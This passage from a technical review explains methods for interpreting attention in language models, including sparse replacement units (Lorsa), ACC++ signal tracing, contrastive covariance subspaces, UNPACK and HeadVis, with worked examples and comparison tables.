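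The number of units that share an attention pattern is a design choice. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide from the Fudan University team that developed the method, gives an example configuration for Qwen3-1.7B with 65,536 units but only 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 units share each pattern. Sixteen is the minimum that the guide allows for a model with 16 heads per layer. The guide also recommends initializing the QK weights from the original model's.

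Lorsa's reconstruction error is generally higher than that of SAEs trained on the same attention layers. An SAE has an easier task because it receives the layer's output and has to reconstruct it, while Lorsa has to predict that output from the layer's input. The two methods' errors tend to be large on the same tokens and point in similar directions, so He and colleagues suspect that both kinds of sparse dictionary miss the same parts of the model's representation.

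Most Lorsa units also stay inactive, so the number of useful units is much smaller than the total. According to the project page for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software library, a likely cause is that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions of the residual stream, and initializing the dictionary within those dimensions improves training.

### Complete Replacement Models

With transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention, every layer of a model has a sparse replacement. He et al. first combined the two in a two-layer transformer. They alternated between tracing an output back through the units and finding the feature pairs that contributed to the units' attention scores. This produced a clear graph of induction, including why the units attended where they did. The model was too limited to show anything more complicated.

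On February 12, 2026, OpenMOSS introduced larger versions, which it calls *Complete Replacement Models* (CRMs), in the report *Bridging the Attention Gap*. That April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users could generate CRM graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits. The dictionaries on Neuronpedia have about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at each token.

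In a CRM graph, circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa units. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier tokens contributed to the unit's activation in other texts. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a panel also lists the query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention, individually and in pairs. This list resembles QK attribution, but it explains the attention pattern of a Lorsa unit instead of that of an original head. When one unit represents the joint behavior of several heads, an analyst no longer needs to choose which head to expand.

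#### Edges and fixed patterns

Neuronpedia doesn't specify how the software computes the edges, but the computation very likely still uses fixed attention patterns. A Lorsa unit's activation is linear in the residual stream only if its pattern $A^{g(i)}_{qk}$ is constant. The separate panel for query and key features also suggests that the edges don't include those features' influence on attention.

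If so, a query feature that only directs attention still has no edge to the unit. An analyst can find the feature by opening the panel, but can't follow its influence through the graph to the answer.

#### The cost in reconstruction error

Standard attribution graphs introduce no reconstruction error at attention layers, because they use the model's own OV circuits and recorded attention patterns. Lorsa adds an error at each of these layers, and in the tests on Pythia-160M it left about 11% of the variance unexplained. As with transcoders, error terms can restore an exact match with the original model, but part of the attribution then goes to them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the effect with a *replacement score*, the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the answer that never passes through an error node.

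The losses can accumulate along a path. Suppose a path has five MLP steps and five attention steps, and an error node supplies 10% of the influence at each replaced step. If only the MLPs are replaced, the features account for $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence. Replacing attention too lowers this to $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The numbers are invented, and the share of variance a dictionary misses can differ greatly from the share of influence it misses on a particular prompt. But errors of this kind led Kamath and colleagues to reject multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs as nodes for their graphs. The unexplained part can also be essential to the model, as in an earlier type of feature circuit described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), where removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

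A low error wouldn't show that the explanation is right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a model that performs a task in two steps and a transcoder that reproduces its output in one. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph leaves out the intermediate step. Lorsa could make a similar mistake with attention. Its QK circuits only have to help reproduce the layer's output, so they might respond to different features from those that determine where the original heads attend. Researchers could check this by removing the listed features from the query or key inputs of the original heads and measuring whether the heads' attention changes. Kamath and colleagues used this kind of intervention in Haiku.

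Replacing attention layers with sparse units is most useful when several heads share a behavior. Half of the units in Pythia-160M come mainly from one head. For those, an analyst could expand that head's scores instead and avoid the reconstruction error that replacement adds, though the head's other behaviors might still complicate the result.

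## Explaining attention without a replacement model

QK attribution and Lorsa both need sparse dictionaries, which take compute to train and leave part of the model's activity unexplained. Several research groups instead start from a head's query and key matrices, which are already in the model, or from the head's behavior over many prompts.

### The directions a head compares

A *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK circuit, it gives

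$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T, \qquad s_{qk} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_q)(v_i\cdot x_k)$$

Each piece reads one direction, $u_i$, from the residual stream at the query position and one direction, $v_i$, from the residual stream at the key position. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly the two interact. The query directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the key directions. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 pieces, so its score is a sum of 64 products, whereas a table of feature pairs might have 10,000 entries.

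In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that few of the 64 products matter at once. On "John and Mary" prompts, they treated the largest group of products that added up to zero or less as noise. Usually 20 or fewer products remained, often just two or three, and which ones remained depended on the prompt.

It isn't obvious why a singular direction should correspond to anything meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proves that singular directions align with features under certain conditions, and confirms some of the theory's predictions in GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can line up with singular directions only if they are nearly at right angles to each other, so a head with 64 directions can't have a separate one for each of 100 features. If two singular values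 are equal, rotating the corresponding directions together leaves the matrix unchanged, so neither direction has a special meaning.

### Attention-causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) used these directions to trace the causes of attention. Given a head that attends to some token, their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written to that subspace. An upstream component is a token embedding, an earlier head or an earlier MLP.

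The softmax makes this search difficult, so ACC replaces it with a linear measure called *relative attention*, which is the key's score minus the average score of the other keys. It is positive whenever a key receives more than an even share of the attention, and it splits exactly among components and directions. But a key can have high relative attention and still receive little attention if another key's score is much higher. Suppose one of ten keys has a score of 5, another has a score of 8, and the other eight have scores of 0. The key with a score of 5 has a relative attention of 4.1 but receives only 5% of the attention.

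ACC also identified signals behind many heads' attention to the start of a text. Franco and Crovella found them at the key tokens in GPT-2 and at the query tokens in Gemma-2 2B.

### How ACC++ works

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes their successor method, ACC++, which works with the softmax itself. It needs one forward pass, and the rest is arithmetic on the recorded activations.

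The analyst or the program picks a head and a pair of tokens with high attention between them. The program writes the residual stream at the query token as the sum of the upstream components' outputs, and projects each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a *candidate signal*. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, 144 upstream components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates. ACC had chosen the components and the directions separately, so its signals covered more dimensions than necessary.

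A candidate contributes to the score of every key, and the candidates together add up to the full row of scores. To rank them, Franco and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, an existing method that averages a gradient along a path. The path multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. If candidate $m$ contributes $c_{mj}$ to the score of key $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the weight of that key at point $t$, the candidate's attribution for the attention to key $k$ is

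$$\text{IG}_m = \int_0^1 p_k(t)\Big(c_{mk} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{mj}\Big)\,dt$$

The integrand is the softmax derivative. Averaging it along the path avoids saturation because the path begins with equal attention to every key, where the softmax responds strongly. For two keys with scores of 6 and 0, integrated gradients give the correct effect of 0.498, while the ordinary gradient gives 0.015. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the real weight and an even share.

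The program then removes the candidate with the highest attribution, recomputes the softmax, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation. Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 to 2.5 times an even share because the distribution of attention weights bends in that range in all three models they examined. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb.

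An invented example with three keys shows why the whole row matters:

| Candidate | "Maria" | "Anna" | "the" | Attribution for "Maria" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| **Score** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **0.53** |

"Maria" receives 87% of the attention. Candidate A contributes most to the score for "Maria" but has no effect on the pattern, because it raises the scores of all keys equally. B raises the score for "Maria" relative to "the" but not relative to "Anna". Removing C lowers the weight on "Maria" to 47%, which is below the threshold of 50% (1.5 times an even share), so the program stops and returns C alone. An analyst using QK attribution would have to compare the tables for all three keys to reach this conclusion.

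Signals on the key side work similarly, except that a candidate covers what one component wrote along one direction at every key. Removing a candidate can therefore lower one key's weight by raising another key's score.

To build a circuit, the program starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It explains the attention of each head among them, then repeats this for the heads that supplied the signals. It can't continue through an MLP, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. The greedy removal also may not find the smallest possible set.

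### One matrix per head

In models with rotary embeddings, ACC had to use a separate matrix for every distance between tokens. ACC++ changes the token vectors instead, which also takes care of any bias that the model adds to its queries and keys. If $b_Q$ is the query bias and $R_q$ the rotation at position $q$, it replaces the stream at the query position with

$$\tilde x_q = W_Q^{+}\,R_q\,(W_Q x_q + b_Q)$$

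Here $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, which satisfies $W_QW_Q^{+}=I$ when the rows of $W_Q$ are linearly independent. Multiplying $\tilde x_q$ by $W_Q$ therefore gives exactly the rotated query, bias included. With the same step on the key side, every score can be computed from one fixed $W_{QK}$, so each head needs only one SVD. Franco and colleagues checked that the matrices in their models are far enough from singular for this to work numerically.

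Position still affects the result because the rotation now acts on the vector a component writes. A component that writes the same vector at two positions can contribute along different singular directions at each.

### Smaller graphs, partly readable

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC. The table gives the average number of edges on three tasks: completing "John and Mary" sentences, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year.

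| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Years | GPT-2 Small | 594 | 81 |

By construction, removing the signals brings each head's attention below the threshold, so ACC's extra edges were unnecessary by that standard. This doesn't show that the smaller graph explains the model's answer. Two other results are relevant to that question. The graphs agree with reference circuits about as well as graphs from ACC and several patching methods. On the name task, removing or strengthening the signals changed the model's performance more than doing the same to random signals, even though the stream hardly changed.

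A trace takes 5 to 10 seconds for the small models on ordinary processors and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a data-center graphics chip.

Most signals use a single singular direction, which makes it practical to look for texts that activate them. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal from its 40 highest-scoring token pairs. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those pairs and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the top examples significantly more often:

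| Model | Interpretable signals | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and an earlier study of SAE features reported 0.76. The test only separates signals from noise, so a vague description can still pass. The result for Gemma is a concern because Gemma is the largest of the three models and the closest to those people use. With only three models, though, size may not explain the result.

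### Different wordings, different circuits

Because ACC++ takes little compute, Franco and colleagues could trace 3,000 versions of the name task, covering 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. They then grouped the circuits by the number of shared edges and directions.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two groups according to which name comes first, and the wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, the wording matters more than the order of the names. In Gemma-2 2B, neither divides the circuits cleanly.

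The signals suggest a reason for the split in GPT-2. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair, and an earlier head writes a matching signal at "to". Head 9 in layer 9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name. The texts that activate this signal most include code where a variable ending in "Y" follows one ending in "X". When the answer is the first name, the same head relies on more general signals for parallel structure, and its query-side signals point in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

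Kissane and colleagues had already found, using SAE features, that the prompts in this task fall into two kinds. Two quite different methods now agree, so the split is more likely to be real. With such a split, an average over many prompts can describe a circuit that the model doesn't use on any of them.

The same pattern appears across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. It uses mostly the same heads for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some signals are specific to a language. More closely related languages share more signals, although this finding is based on only six language pairs.

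### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the ACC++ trace, the embedding of "Dallas" supplies signals that identify the city. One head moves information from "state" to "containing". A later match between "containing" and "Dallas" marks "Dallas" as having a predictable continuation. At the end of the prompt, head 3 in layer 16 connects "is" with "capital".

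In the next and decisive step, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal for geographic associations at "is". This signal makes head 5 in layer 18 attend from "is" to "Dallas", and the head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Two later MLPs and another head strengthen the answer.

Neuronpedia hosts a frozen-attention graph for the same prompt and model, with transcoder features as its nodes. Such graphs describe the intermediate facts better. Hanna and colleagues intervened on the Texas features and showed that the model uses a representation of the state, but Texas isn't among the main steps that Franco and colleagues describe. If MLPs compute "Texas" or "Austin" at the "Dallas" token and head 5 carries the result, ACC++ would miss that computation, because its edges into a head cover only the causes of attention and don't continue back through MLPs.

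The frozen graph has the opposite gap. It can show that information went from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but it has no edge for the influence of layer 17's MLP on where head 5 attends. An analyst who wants both parts would need both graphs, and matching them is awkward because the frozen graph's nodes are features, while the other graph's are whole components.

The labels in the Dallas trace are also less certain than the edges. They come from a stronger language model than the one used in the large test, and the judge didn't score them. The intervention experiments used other tasks, so they don't confirm the trace's sequence of steps.

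### Subspaces for a chosen concept

ACC++ takes its directions from the weights and looks for meanings afterward. Lee and colleagues begin with a concept, such as "this item is a fruit", and find the part of a head's query-key space that matches it. They collect query vectors $q$ together with keys $k$ that match the concept and keys that don't, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

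Anything the two groups of keys share cancels out. An SVD of this *contrastive covariance* gives the concept's directions on each side, and the number of large singular values gives the concept's rank.

The first test used small attention heads trained on artificial data with two hidden variables, so the right answer was known. The method recovered the rank of both variables when the head had enough dimensions for them. With too few dimensions, the head represented the variables in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

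The heads studied in Llama 3.1-8B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, had rank 1. Exchanging the category parts of two keys, one from the requested category and one from another, moved much but not all of the attention from the first key to the second, so the heads must also use something else.

A second task linked nine objects to nine boxes and required the model to identify, for example, which box held the jam. Some heads find the box using both the object's place in the order, which takes two or three dimensions, and its identity, which takes nine or ten. Changing both the order and identity parts of the keys moved most of the attention to another box.

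Lee and colleagues can also split an attention score into parts for order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favored one wrong box and the identity part favored a different wrong box, a difference that the final attention pattern would not show. Because the subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part the analyst removes first. A greater limitation is that the analyst must think of the concept beforehand and write prompts that isolate it.

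### Sending credit through queries and keys

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) extends attribution to queries and keys without tracing individual features. Its method, UNPACK, treats attention and MLPs as the same operation. Both compute selection scores, apply a nonlinear function, and use the result to weight a set of values. These values come from other tokens in attention, while each neuron in an MLP has a fixed value.

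UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit and works backward. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the tokens the head attended to, then among the earlier components that supplied the queries, keys and values, whereas a frozen-attention graph follows only the values. UNPACK continues until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

On 100 "John and Mary" prompts with GPT-2 Small, UNPACK gave the correct name more credit than any other token 97% of the time. A version that followed only the keys did so 21% of the time, or 58% when Chen and colleagues ignored the start-of-text marker. They didn't test a version that followed only the values, so the comparison doesn't measure what attribution misses when attention is frozen.

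In a harder test, UNPACK traced the logit of the repeated name and gave 22% of the positive credit to the name's first mention and 7% to its second. In prompts with no repetition, a name in the second position received 24% of the credit for its own logit. The lower credit for the second mention fits earlier work on this task, in which the second mention triggers heads that suppress the name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

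However, the amounts of credit depend on conventions, such as giving queries, keys and values a third each, whatever their real importance on the prompt. Like a softmax, UNPACK ignores changes that raise every key's score equally, but it doesn't recompute the attention weights after removing anything. All the tests use one well-understood task. The rankings were most useful when Chen and colleagues already knew whether to look at queries, keys or values, which an analyst studying an unfamiliar behavior wouldn't know.

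### Checking a head on ordinary text

A name based on how a head behaves on one prompt can be misleading. The "year head", for example, also measures line width. Analysts can check such names with HeadVis, a tool from Luger and colleagues. It plots all of a model's heads by measures such as how strongly they perform induction, and shows the texts on which a chosen head is most active. Analysts can also expand individual scores into features or, on Anthropic's internal version, type in new text.

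In ordinary text, for example, the head that attends to the odd one out attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is most associated with. This ruled out the obvious guess that the head connects players with their teams, and led to the controlled sentences about cities and countries.

HeadVis also produced the plots in which the line-width head's three behaviors formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues use such clusters only to generate hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

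Luger and colleagues argue that finding a head with several behaviors is not evidence of attention superposition, in which behaviors are spread across heads. A head can write in many directions, so it can do several unrelated jobs without help from other heads. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model, despite the count of Lorsa units that draw on several heads.

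### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Training | Unit of explanation | Treatment of the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | SAEs at every layer | Pair of features | Explains one key's score at a time |
| ACC++ | None | One component's output along one direction | Recomputes the weight over all keys |
| Contrastive covariances | None, but needs prompts for each concept | Subspace for a chosen concept | Explains scores, with interventions on the attention weights |
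| UNPACK | None | Component or token | Ignores equal shifts, without recomputing weights |
| HeadVis | A feature dictionary, for its attributions only | Head, or pair of features | Displays real weights, but explains one score at a time |

ACC++ has the best account of competition between keys, but the units in QK attribution are easier to read. The scoring in ACC++ doesn't depend on its particular units. SAE features, together with the bias and error, also add up to the residual stream, so a researcher could use them as the candidates and keep the integrated gradients and greedy removal. The researcher would again have to train SAEs and accept their reconstruction errors, but would no longer have to search by hand for inhibitory features at competing keys.

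Better units might also come from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the query and key matrices into subcomponents and measures how strongly each query-key pair interacts. One query subcomponent is highly active on forms of "to be", but has no causal importance on some of those tokens. It influences attention only when an earlier token activates a key subcomponent that it interacts with strongly. A description of the texts that activate a query unit is therefore not enough to explain it, whichever method supplied the unit.
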